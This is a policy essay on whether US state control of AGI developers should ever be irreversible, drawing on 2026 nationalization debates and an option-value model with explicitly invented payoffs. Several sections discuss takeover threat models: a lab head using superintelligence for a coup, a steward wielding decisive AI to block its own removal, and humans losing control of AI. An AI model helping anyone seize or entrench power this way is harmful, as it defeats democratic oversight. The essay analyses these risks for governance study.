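# Should State Control over AGI Developers Ever Be Irreversible?

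## What permanent state control over an AGI developer would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. A few private companies are trying to build it, and in 2026 American politicians began to discuss openly how much of this development the state should direct or own. Their discussion raises the question of whether a state that takes control of an AGI developer must ever give up that control, and whether it should even be able to. Some people think an AI strong enough to decide a war must never return to private owners. Others worry more that no court or electorate could remove a government that controls such an AI.

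### Why the question arose in 2026

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that, until early 2026, state control of AI developers came up mostly in AI safety circles, classified policy discussions and scenario writing. Then the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, over military use. Anthropic was willing to serve lawful national-security purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department reportedly objected. Both sides agreed that the state should have the technology but disagreed about who should set the limits on its use.

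In June, President Donald Trump told reporters that making the public a partner in the AI companies would be "a beautiful thing", as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. According to a Reuters report carried by CTV News, OpenAI's executives suggested that every leading American AI firm put 5% of its equity into a vehicle modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. That fund is a state-owned corporation that began with oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public stake to be half of each big AI company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes CNBC's figure of about $42.6 billion for a 5% stake in OpenAI, based on the company's March valuation of $852 billion.

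Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and added that a stake in the AI labs would probably need an act of Congress. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a bid for favour with the administration. In a late September interview with TIME magazine, Trump said no to nationalizing the leading labs. But when asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He was open to this even though he warned in the same interview that regulation can put companies out of business (TIME transcript, 2026). *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

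Others want the state to go much further. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into government agencies if investors abandon them. Research would go to something like a national laboratory, and the data centres would run like a public water or power utility. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) bases his case on danger rather than market failure. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted to hold. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management, always in the name of safety, security, jobs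 or shared wealth.

People have so far argued mostly about whether the state should step in, and much less about how long it should stay. Schneier and Sanders, for instance, do not discuss whether a later Congress could sell the new agencies they propose back to investors, or whether it should be free to.

### What counts as control

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Each model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A company that surrenders its weights to the state can therefore keep a copy, and so can a state that later returns them, which would be impossible with a physical asset such as a steelworks.

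The arguments about permanence mostly concern a decisive capability, meaning an AI capability that would let its holder overpower rivals that lacked it, including states. A capability can therefore stop being decisive when rivals catch up, even if the capability itself hasn't changed. Schneier and Sanders put open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind the leading labs. If that gap persists, a model that would be alarming in one company's sole possession this year may be commonplace next year.

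State control is the state's power to decide what a developer trains, who may use it and who holds the weights. The definition leaves out ownership because a state can have either ownership or control without the other.

A government can own part of a company without controlling it. When the US government bought roughly 10% of Intel in August 2025, it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A 5% stake in OpenAI would not, by itself, let the government stop a training run. It might even make the government less willing to use its other powers because, as Axios points out, the government would have a financial interest whenever it considered limiting an OpenAI release.

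A "golden share" can give a government strong control whatever its size, because it carries special rights, typically vetoes. One with a veto over who receives an AGI's weights would do so even if it were worth one dollar. The Trump administration obtained a golden share in US Steel when it approved the company's merger with Japan's Nippon Steel, and it has taken direct equity positions in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. Critics at the R Street Institute say that supporters present such stakes in AI as a middle path between full nationalization and independence, and they argue that state ownership of transformative technology firms has reliably led to stagnation and cronyism. Whether or not that is right, it concerns how well the firms perform rather than how much control the state has.

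A state can also control a developer without owning any of it. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the wide release of its model GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, days after a government order led Anthropic to suspend its own most advanced models. The state owned no part of either company. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to seize China's AI labs, since it can already steer them through party channels, model registration, security reviews, procurement and the allocation of computing power. Seizure could also drive away a lab's best researchers, and a lab that loses them falls behind however much computing power the state gives it.

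AI-governance researchers have a name for this gradual kind of control: soft nationalization. On this view a government that worries about AI will not wake up one morning and expropriate a trillion-dollar industry. It will pull one policy lever after another, each a little stronger than the last, and turn to outright ownership only if the levers fail. There are precedents for most of the levers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. In 2008 the government replaced the chief executives of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac while private investors kept their shares. For AI, the Cairo Review sketches a likely American sequence:

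- visibility, in which developers report large training runs, computing clusters and incidents, and officials test models;
- conditional permission, in which the government has a say over certain training runs, deployments and releases of weights;
- operational integration, with classified development, secure facilities and government priority over capacity.

The journal expects "hard" nationalization to become a serious option only after these fail or after a crisis. By its account, the United States has begun to move in this direction. An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing but set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. By August, the White House was discussing with the companies a finished voluntary framework for testing models' cybersecurity risk (Gioino, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’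 governance*, 2026). Such access is not yet control in the sense used here, since an official who may examine a model cannot necessarily forbid it. It is less clear how voluntary the access will remain, as several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access and constant consultation, whatever the order requires.

The steps needed to reverse soft nationalization are harder to identify than those needed to reverse an expropriation, where a later parliament knows which statute to repeal. Under soft nationalization, control builds up through contracts, clearances, informal requests and occasional vetoes, with no single act establishing it. A government could therefore sincerely announce the end of its control and still leave most of it in place.

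### Three things that can be irreversible

"Permanent state control" can mean permanently keeping a developer under state control, keeping a particular group of officials in control of the state's powers, or excluding private owners. Writers often shift between these meanings, and the arguments for and against permanence differ considerably for each.

The state controls a developer through its shares, vetoes, contracts and custody of the weights. Some of these are easy to end. Trump told Fortune he thought the government could get out of Intel by selling its shares slowly over time (Malay Mail, 2026). Custody of a dangerous model is much harder to end, because there is no market where the state could sell it a little at a time and observe the effects.

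The steward is the group of officials, distinct from the state itself, who exercise state control at a given time. In a working democracy, the steward changes every few years. Any stake or veto that one administration acquires passes to the next, which may have different plans for it, so state control could last for a century under dozens of stewards. People who fear a government that nobody can remove fear a permanent steward, and that fear would be just as reasonable if the steward governed through nominally private companies.

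Excluding private owners means that no private party may hold a given capability, regardless of who governs or which agency or contractor does the work. A country can maintain this exclusion without making any other arrangement permanent. The United States, for example, has barred private ownership of nuclear warheads through many presidencies and more than one change in the contractor that runs the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

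A country could treat decisive AI the same way. Its law might forbid any private party to hold the weights of a model above some threshold, while the officials in charge still answered to voters and courts, and the legislature could still break up or shut down the agency that trained the models. The opposite combination is also possible. Schneier and Sanders would put two developers in public hands but expect that some private labs may continue alongside them, so the state would control particular companies without excluding anyone from the field.

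A state can end its control over a developer without a return, meaning a transfer of control or capabilities from the state to private owners. For example, it can close the developer or move the developer's work to another public body. Someone can therefore oppose every return and still accept some reversals of state control.

A permanent ban on private possession of one named model would soon be pointless, because a capability is decisive only while rivals lack it. A ban on whatever capability is decisive at the time would remain useful, but the steward, or a body the steward may be able to influence, would have to keep deciding what it covers. Even the cleanest version of permanent exclusion therefore leaves officials with a large discretionary power, and who can take that power away remains an open question.

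### What makes control hard to undo

Irreversible control, in the strict sense, is state control that no later government, court or electorate could end in practice. Law, practice and power can each make control harder to end, in very different ways.

Law can make state control more durable by entrenching it, which means making it harder to change than ordinary law. Mexico took over its oil industry in 1938 and amended its constitution in 1960 to bar private oil contracts. Letting private companies back in then required another amendment, which needed more than an ordinary majority and the consent of most state legislatures. Mexico passed one in 2013, so entrenchment delayed the reversal for decades but did not prevent it.

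State control can become permanent in practice even if the law allows a return to private control. When the US government took Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship in 2008, the Treasury secretary spoke of a "time out". For years afterwards the Treasury collected nearly all their profits, so the companies could not build up the capital they needed to stand alone. More than fifteen years later they were still under state control, though no statute had made the arrangement permanent.

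An AI developer could lose the means to operate independently faster than a mortgage company. Suppose a government merged the leading firms into a centralized project, meaning a single state-run or state-directed project that alone trains the most capable models. Researchers would take government posts or leave the field, investors would put their money elsewhere, and there would be no separate companies left to return anything to. Schneier and Sanders accept part of this in their own plan, which would cut researchers' pay to civil-service levels and let dissatisfied researchers leave. They also observe that frontier models lose their value within months, so weights returned to a company after five years would be obsolete.

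Still, this barrier is probably weaker than it looks as long as people can buy computing power. People who distrusted the existing organizations founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, and others could do the same. If the state also held all the large computing clusters, new founders couldn't get the computing power they need to start.

Control can become irreversible when its holder is powerful enough to defeat any attempt at removal. In Myanmar's 1990 election, the opposition won about four fifths of the seats, but the army kept governing. A steward with a decisive capability might be in a stronger position than any army, since by definition its opponents could not match that capability. In practice, the distinction between the state's hold and the steward's hold would then disappear, because nobody could end the state's control without the cooperation of people who are able to refuse.

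Some of these barriers are also easier for outsiders to see than others. Anyone can read an entrenched law. An auditor can count the engineers, chips and capital left in private hands and estimate what a return to private control would take. But outsiders may not learn whether a steward could block its own removal until somebody tries to remove it.

### Three answers to test

One answer treats reversibility as important for safety. Nobody knows how AGI will behave or how well a state would look after it, so there is value in being able to change the decision once more is known. This is called option value. The most important case is effective removal, where others end state control because the steward abuses it. A country that gives up that possibility is relying on no future steward ever being dangerous.

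A different answer rests on democracy and would apply even if the steward behaved perfectly. People should be able to change how they are governed, and today's voters have no obvious right to settle the matter for later ones. OpenAI writes that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules for AI. That principle can justify taking control from a company, but it also seems to give a later electorate the right to hand control back or abolish it.

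The remaining answer treats reversibility as a risk and holds that permanent state control is safest. Any mechanism that allows a justified return to private control also allows a mistaken one, made even though the state was managing the capability well. A company could lobby for the return, a government short of money could sell, or a court could order it on grounds unrelated to safety. The state can buy back a firm in an ordinary industry, but it may be unable to recover a decisive capability, because the new private owner could be strong enough to refuse.

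These answers conflict less than they first appear to, because the fear of abuse is about the officials in control and the fear of a mistaken return is about private owners. Someone could consistently want the public to always be able to remove those officials and also want to bar the officials from ever selling the capability.

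## The case for never returning decisive capabilities to private hands

The reasons people give for taking control of AGI developers are often also reasons for keeping it. If a decisive capability is dangerous in private hands before the state takes control, it will usually be just as dangerous if the state later returns it.

### Force must stay with the state

The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force. In March 2026, the economist Noah Smith applied that idea to AI in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, a Noahpinion essay about the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. Smith reasons that if a private militia could beat the army, the government could no longer make laws or protect anyone. American law therefore lets citizens own guns but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. Although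 one nuclear bomb would not defeat the US military, the military could not stop its owner from destroying a city.

Many people in the AI industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon. Smith concludes that a company demanding full control of such AI is in effect demanding the right to own nuclear weapons. He doesn't think competition between such companies would help, because the country would then have several armed private powers instead of one.

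Shortly before, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had made a similar argument, which Gruber (2026) quoted on 2 March. Thompson's starting point is that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. If AI is comparable to nuclear weapons, its maker is building a power base that could rival the US military, and Thompson thinks no government would tolerate that. He sees two possible outcomes. Either the company accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes its chief executive.

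Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the point in June 2024, in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a chapter of a widely read essay series. He writes about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, and thinks the head of a private lab that built it could plausibly stage a coup against the US government. Such a person would not even need the lab's employees to cooperate, because AI would already be doing most of their jobs. Coups normally depend on many people following orders, and Aschenbrenner himself counts generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks on government. (A government that replaced its soldiers with AI would lose that check too.)

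This argument has no end date, because a state needs to be stronger than any private army in 2050 just as much as in 2027. Time alone gives it no reason to return a capability that would let a company defeat it. But a monopoly on force doesn't require public ownership. Thompson's first outcome leaves Anthropic a private company. Private firms also build warplanes, and few people think this threatens the state, because the firms cannot use the planes or sell them abroad without permission.

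The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes, objects to the government's methods. Ball agrees that private firms probably shouldn't set policy limits for the military, but he thinks the government should have just cancelled Anthropic's contract. He argues that by threatening to ruin the company, the government told every investor that property is safe only until someone wants it for national security. Smith replies that the state's monopoly on force comes before property rights.

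His reply is convincing only for a capability that could defeat the state, and Thompson concedes that current models are nowhere near that. With a lower threshold, the argument would cover too much. The public already uses AI agents, which Smith himself describes as weapons because an angry teenager might one day use one to obtain a deadly virus. Yet he accepts that societies tolerate some dangerous machines, such as cars, for their economic value. The ability to do great harm can't be enough to justify permanent exclusion, or the state would have to take back products that millions of people use at work.

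### Nobody elected the owners

Another argument, which applies even if no company ever attempts a coup, starts from the premise that decisions about military power belong to people whom voters can dismiss. Thompson points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is not accountable to voters, while the Department of War answers to an elected president.

Spencer Ackerman extends this reasoning from the military to the wider economy. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (Forever Wars, November 2025), he argued that if AI is as vital to national security as its owners claim, it is too important to leave to a handful of billionaires, and only the state can match their power. By October 2026 he was calling for outright nationalization, in the article that likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction. When some readers thought he wanted a bailout, he replied in *No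 Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, because this is a question of sovereignty and the people must win.

Aschenbrenner reaches a similar conclusion from a more conservative starting point. He writes that the Constitution, the courts and the habits of American public life have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

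The monopoly argument would support a dictatorship's control as much as a democracy's, as Smith says. The accountability argument works only for a government that voters can remove, so it cannot support control that no later electorate could end. Under such control, officials would be no more accountable than a chief executive.

The argument's implications are less clear if a fully informed elected legislature votes to return a capability. The new owners would hold it with the voters' consent but would not answer to them afterwards. A supporter of permanent control can reply that voters should not be able to delegate a power they could never take back. Whether they could take it back depends largely on what happens to the model weights.

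### Copied weights cannot come back

Suppose a government returns the weights of a decisive model to a company in 2032 and changes its mind in 2034. It can seize the company's servers, but it has no way to know whether an employee, a customer or a foreign spy has kept a copy. The company may also have used the model to train a better one. On this reasoning, a government that is unsure in 2032 should keep the weights, because it can still return them later.

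Aschenbrenner supplies the factual premise for this case, although he uses it to argue for early state involvement rather than against any later return. He describes model weights as literally a copy of superintelligence, and he thinks a private company probably could not protect them against the full force of Chinese espionage. Researchers would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and they would have to work in secure facilities and accept limits on their freedom to leave. The data centres would need physical security that only a government can provide.

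*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might secure a national AI effort, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. If that is even roughly right, returning weights to a company could also give them to foreign intelligence services, and no American court could order those services to delete them.

Still, model weights are useless without the computing power to run them. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, treat control over specialized chips as a main way to stop dangerous AI development. A government that could shut down a company's data centres could undo much of the effect of returning a capability to that company, even without recovering the weights. A shutdown would fail if the company had already become strong enough to resist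 it, or if a copy of the weights had reached a country with its own chips.

A government could also keep a model's weights and let private companies sell services that run on them, much as customers already use closed models without having the weights. It could refuse dangerous requests, and because it could end a company's access in an afternoon, this arrangement would be far easier to reverse than handing over the weights.

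The ease of copying also makes permanent exclusion difficult. A state that wanted to keep a capability out of private hands permanently would have to search for hidden copies from the first day. If the state keeps the weights, returning the capability remains possible only while somebody can still make the officials in charge give them up. Barnett and Scher (2025) raise this difficulty in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* when they discuss how a national AI project could change course. The people in power might have to give up that power, and someone would need to give them a reason to do so.

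### Regulation needs a stronger state

Any proposal to return decisive capabilities to private hands would presumably include rules such as licences, audits and limits on military sales. Companies obey such rules because the state can ultimately use force against them. A company with a decisive capability that the state lacked could refuse to comply and win any resulting conflict. Regulation therefore could not replace state control of that company, however well it works for aircraft or medicines.

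Aschenbrenner himself objects to regulation because it is slow. He thinks it might suit gradual AI development, but he expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems at increasing speed. Officials might then have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look doubtful, just as spies report that China has stolen the weights. He compares this to fighting a war. The need for such quick decisions is a good reason for emergency control, but it no longer applies once progress slows down, while the worry about a company too strong to regulate would remain.

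Barnett and Scher also consider light regulation of private developers untenable, and they expect governments to step in as AI begins to affect national security. They are unsure whether having several private developers would spread power more evenly, as some people hope, because someone planning to seize power could still use tools such as extortion, and because AI seems likely to produce great economic inequality even with many developers.

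So far, though, the American government has had little trouble getting its way. According to The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly told Anthropic in February 2026 that if it would not provide a Claude model for any lawful military use, the government would either compel it under the Defense Production Act or declare it a supply-chain risk. That declaration would have made other companies that do business with the government prove they had cut Anthropic out of their work. Anthropic kept to its limits in that dispute, but it obeyed the government's order in June, which a company too powerful to regulate would not have needed to do.

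Companies can also weaken regulation by ordinary political means. In his Forever Wars essay, Ackerman describes an industry that spends heavily on elections and is trying to make the state dependent on its products. This makes good rules harder to achieve, but banks and arms manufacturers do similar things, and most democracies haven't concluded that banking must be public for ever. The argument for permanent exclusion has to rest on the ability to defeat the state outright, which those industries lack.

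### Who asks for permanence

None of this reasoning settles whether a government should keep a few dangerous models or entire companies, and the writers who offer it want quite different things.

Aschenbrenner says he is mainly making a forecast, not a recommendation, although he also calls a government project the only sane option. In his account, the government would keep military uses of superintelligence, apparently for good, but AI companies would go back to developing civilian uses privately once the world had stabilized. He compares this to Boeing, which can sell stealth fighters only to the government but can sell airliners to anyone. Even during the emergency, he expects something like defence contracting, or a joint venture of AI labs, cloud providers and the government. He notes that this would give private companies a larger role than they have in nuclear weapons, where they help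 make components but may not possess a complete weapon.

Aschenbrenner forecast some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, democratic countries to form a coalition, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a check of his predictions as of 21 May 2026, found no merger, no trillions in funding and no such coalition. The government had not used the Defense Production Act to start a project, and it had loosened export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted secrets and technology locked down.

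Washington has become much more involved since then, above all through its interventions in June 2026. That month, Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warned fellow executives that those who want to nationalize the labs had momentum (Fortune, 2026). But the labs remain separate, competing private companies. Aschenbrenner was right that the government would start taking AI seriously. The project he predicted has not appeared, though his deadline for it is the end of 2028.

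Barnett and Scher state the monopoly argument in a single sentence. While discussing how a US project might absorb other developers, they remark that centralization may be crucial to keeping the state's monopoly on violence. They nevertheless reject the project as too dangerous. Their ratings of four broad risks show why the case for state possession looks weaker to them than to Aschenbrenner:

| Risk | Private developers, light regulation | US national project |
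|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control of AI | High | High |
| Misuse | High | Low |
| War | Mid | High |
| Lock-in of bad values or regimes | Mid | High |

These are judgements rather than measurements. If they are right, taking AI out of private hands greatly reduces misuse but makes war and a lasting authoritarian regime more likely, and it does nothing about AI that escapes human control. Barnett and Scher would rather build an international "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt frontier development everywhere, and then halt development until developers can justify confidence that it is safe to continue. The halt might last decades, and during it neither companies nor governments would be allowed to build superintelligence, so a state would have nothing to keep or return.

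In his Forever Wars essay, Ackerman calls for confiscation and hopes the owners would face "an uphill struggle to reverse" a takeover, though he admits he has no full programme. Making a takeover hard for the owners to undo is different from preventing a later Congress from undoing it.

Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which would be a poor foundation for permanent state control. The Act lets the president direct parts of the civilian economy for national security, but Congress has to keep renewing it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and in 1953 Congress let the part of the Act that allowed the president to requisition property lapse. Ackerman suggests reviving that provision and, if necessary, adding justices to the Court. A later president with enough votes in Congress could use the same methods to return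 everything to private hands.

Smith and Thompson mainly want AI companies to submit to the state, which doesn't require the state to own them. Of these writers, Aschenbrenner comes closest to supporting a permanent rule, but he limits it to military uses.

### How long a capability stays decisive

At most, then, these arguments support permanently barring private owners from possessing certain capabilities. A government could follow such a rule by guarding a few sets of weights and returning the rest of the company, including its staff, data centres, customers and all the weaker models.

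Even the narrower rule needs care, because a capability is decisive only while rivals lack it. A state that returns a set of weights can keep a copy, and a company with the same model as the government but fewer chips and no army is not in a position to overthrow it. So the monopoly argument may show only that the state must never fall behind, which is a weaker requirement than keeping the capability to itself.

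Equality offers less protection where attack is much easier than defence. In Smith's example, someone who owns one nuclear bomb could destroy a city even though the government has thousands of bombs. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons pose the same problem, since they appear much easier to make than to defend against. If a model could help almost anyone build a biological weapon, the case for keeping it out of private hands doesn't depend on who is ahead. But keeping it out of private hands would achieve little once people could download an equally capable model.

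That may not take long. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed models available to the public. For each downloadable model, he counted the days since a closed model first reached the same score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026 the leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, but the gap grows by a day every day until a better downloadable model appears. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

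Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The cybersecurity figure matters most here because the ability to break into computer systems is closer to military force than a general test score is. Even with that longer gap, a permanent ban on private possession of today's best public model would probably be unenforceable within a year.

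Supporters of permanent exclusion can reasonably reply that public models may not be the ones that matter. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real gap is longer than his figures suggest. A lab that expected a capability to be decisive would also have strong reason not to release it.

Computing power could preserve a lead even after the weights spread. Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million AGIs automating AI research. A rival with the same weights but only enough chips to run a thousand copies could do far less of that research.

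Self-improvement could matter even more. Aschenbrenner thinks automated research might produce a decade of progress in a year. At that speed, a rival three months behind would lack progress that used to take two and a half years, assuming it doesn't speed up as well and can't steal the leader's work. Under those assumptions, today's short gaps are a poor guide to how long a future lead would last.

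A lead is far from certain to grow like this. Barnett and Scher list several ways it could fail to become decisive. Automated research might bring too little improvement to sustain rapid progress, or the leader might run short of chips. Other countries might sabotage the project. A superintelligence might still be unable to stop a nuclear-armed rival from striking back. Aschenbrenner's own expectation that useful downloadable models would trail by a couple of years has also held up badly so far.

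Officials enforcing a ban on private possession of decisive capabilities would need to know what companies had built but not yet released, which they could not learn from public test scores. If rapid AI self-improvement happened inside the government, others might never catch up, and a ban meant to last only while the capability was decisive could then continue indefinitely.

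## What the ability to reverse is worth when the future is uncertain

A ban that might never end is a large commitment for a government that doesn't yet know how AGI will turn out. The government could instead take control now, leave its successors free to end it, and decide whether to make it permanent when people know more. Economists have a method for valuing that freedom, which they first developed for decisions about dams and wild land.

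### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, studied projects that destroy something permanently. A country that leaves a valley wild this decade can still flood it in the next, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compared the average benefits of the two choices but left out the fact that only leaving the valley wild lets the country use what it learns later.

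*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version, which has two periods. In the first, a country either leaves land wild or develops it, and development is irreversible. Let W be the land's value in the second period if it is wild, and D its value if it is developed. Nobody knows W or D at the start, but both become known before the second period begins.

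A country that waited can then pick whichever is larger. At the start it can therefore expect E[max(W, D)], where E stands for the average over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. A planner who ignores the coming information chooses for both periods now and expects only max(E[W], E[D]). Option value is the difference:

option value = E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

It is never negative, because choosing with the facts in hand is at least as good as choosing without them.

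Suppose a dam will certainly be worth 60 in the second period, and the wild valley is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0. The valley is worth 50 on average, so a country that compares averages will build the dam and expect 60. A country that waits will keep the valley if it proves to be worth 100 and build the dam if it doesn't, for an average of 80. The option value is 20, so the country should build at once only if an early start brings more than 20 in extra benefits. The calculation uses plain averages, so the result doesn't depend on aversion to risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, had replaced uncertain benefits with their averages.

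Option value raises the benefit an irreversible choice must offer but doesn't rule the choice out. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) divides option value into two parts. In the valley example, 20 comes from learning, and another 10 comes from being able to build the dam later even if nobody learns anything, because an average dam (60) is worth more than an average valley (50). The second part is easy to overlook in arguments about AGI. A government that keeps its control reversible today can still make it permanent in five years, so supporters of permanence have to show that committing now is better than committing later, not just that permanent control is better than no control.

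Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies similar reasoning to AGI in *AGI and World Government* (2026). If the first AGI project might grow into a de facto world government, Forethought favours a project led by governments under an explicitly interim arrangement that they must renegotiate after a set number of years. It argues that people would design the lasting arrangement better after more thought and with AGI's help. Forethought holds this view only weakly and hasn't weighed it against every other relevant consideration.

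### Learning, and the power to act on it

Fisher explains that option value exists only if the decision maker learns something while waiting and is still free to act on it. Under state control of AGI, either condition could fail while the other holds.

The most important thing to learn is whether the steward will abuse its position. Suppose people start out 70% sure that the steward is good, that good stewards always behave well, and that this one behaves well for five years. If only a fifth of abusive stewards would have behaved well for that long, people should now be about 92% sure, since 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92. But if nine tenths of abusive stewards would have behaved well while waiting until they were stronger, people should be only about 72% sure, and they will have learned almost nothing from the five years.

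*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing. Some side effects of a technology appear only with time, and others only once people use it on a large scale. Similarly, officials who have only tested models haven't yet shown how they would behave with a decisive capability. The paper's solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast a developer may scale up, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. A country could extend a steward's powers gradually in the same way. However, the paper's model assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society, while the firm may not. When the state controls AGI developers, the public has reason to doubt the regulator as well.

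A legal freedom to act can also be unusable in practice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 paper on how companies adopt AI, cites a warning by the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that not every series of decisions contains a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a later decision that matters. A law that lets Congress end state control in 2035 creates a credible right only if the officials in charge then will obey Congress.

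### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the considerations fit together, not how good or bad any real government would be.

Let control by a good steward be worth 10, control by an abusive steward −40, and private possession −5. The steward is good with probability p. If control is reversible, an abusive steward is successfully removed with probability q, and a good steward is removed by mistake with probability r. In either case, the capability returns to private hands.

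Permanent control is worth 10 with probability p and −40 otherwise:

10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

Under reversible control, a good steward keeps the capability with probability 1 − r and loses it with probability r, which gives 10(1 − r) − 5r = 10 − 15r. An abusive steward stays with probability 1 − q and goes with probability q, which gives −40(1 − q) − 5q = −40 + 35q. Altogether, reversible control is worth:

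p(10 − 15r) + (1 − p)(−40 + 35q)

Subtracting this from the value of permanent control leaves 15rp − 35q(1 − p). Permanent control is therefore better than reversible control when

15rp > 35q(1 − p)

The left side is the average loss from mistaken returns, counting a loss of 15 for each one, and the right side is the average gain from removing abusive stewards, counting a gain of 35 for each removal.

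Now suppose removal usually works and mistakes are fairly rare, with q = 0.8 and r = 0.2. Reversible control is then worth 7p − 12(1 − p), or 19p − 12. It beats private possession when 19p − 12 > −5, which means p is above 7/19, or about 0.37. Permanent control beats reversible control when 3p > 28(1 − p), which means p is above 28/31, or about 0.90. Between those two values, reversible control is the best choice.

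If an abusive steward can usually prevent its removal, q might be only 0.1. With r still at 0.2, reversible control is worth 7p − 36.5(1 − p), or 43.5p − 36.5. It beats private possession only when p is above 31.5/43.5, about 0.72. Permanent control beats reversible control when 3p > 3.5(1 − p), which means p is above 3.5/6.5, about 0.54. Reversible control is therefore never the best choice. Permanent control beats private possession when 50p − 40 > −5, so the best choice switches directly from private possession to permanent control at p = 0.70.

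| Chance the steward is good (p) | Private possession | Permanent control | Reversible control, q = 0.8 | Reversible control, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −5 | −30 | −8.2 | −27.8 |
| 0.50 | −5 | −15 | −2.5 | −14.8 |
| 0.70 | −5 | −5 | 1.3 | −6.1 |
| 0.80 | −5 | 0 | 3.2 | −1.7 |
| 0.95 | −5 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 4.8 |

If private possession is worse than a good steward and better than an abusive one, reversible control can be the best choice only if the means of ending control work more often against abusive stewards than against good ones, or q > r. With the invented payoffs, reversible control beats private possession when 15p(1 − r) > 35(1 − p)(1 − q), and it beats permanent control when 35q(1 − p) > 15rp. Some value of p satisfies both conditions only if (1 − q)/(1 − r) is smaller than q/r, which simplifies to q > r. The 15 and the 35 cancel, so the rule doesn't depend on those particular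 payoffs.

The row for p = 0.70 shows how much of the option value remains when those means are unreliable. Permanent control and private possession are both worth −5 in that row. With a perfect right of reversal (q = 1 and r = 0), the country would expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, an improvement of 10.5. With q = 0.8 and r = 0.2, the improvement is 6.3, which is 60% as large. If q falls to 0.1 and r stays at 0.2, the country is worse off than with no right of reversal, because it loses good stewards more often than it removes abusive ones.

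### When the steward can block the reversal

Both versions of the example could have the same law, word for word. They differ only in whether an abusive steward could stop people from using it.

A right of reversal that depends on the steward's cooperation is likely to fail in this way. Abusive officials would ignore a court that correctly ordered them to hand over the weights, while good officials would comply even if the order was a mistake. Such a procedure has a low q and a high r, so it mostly removes officials who should have stayed.

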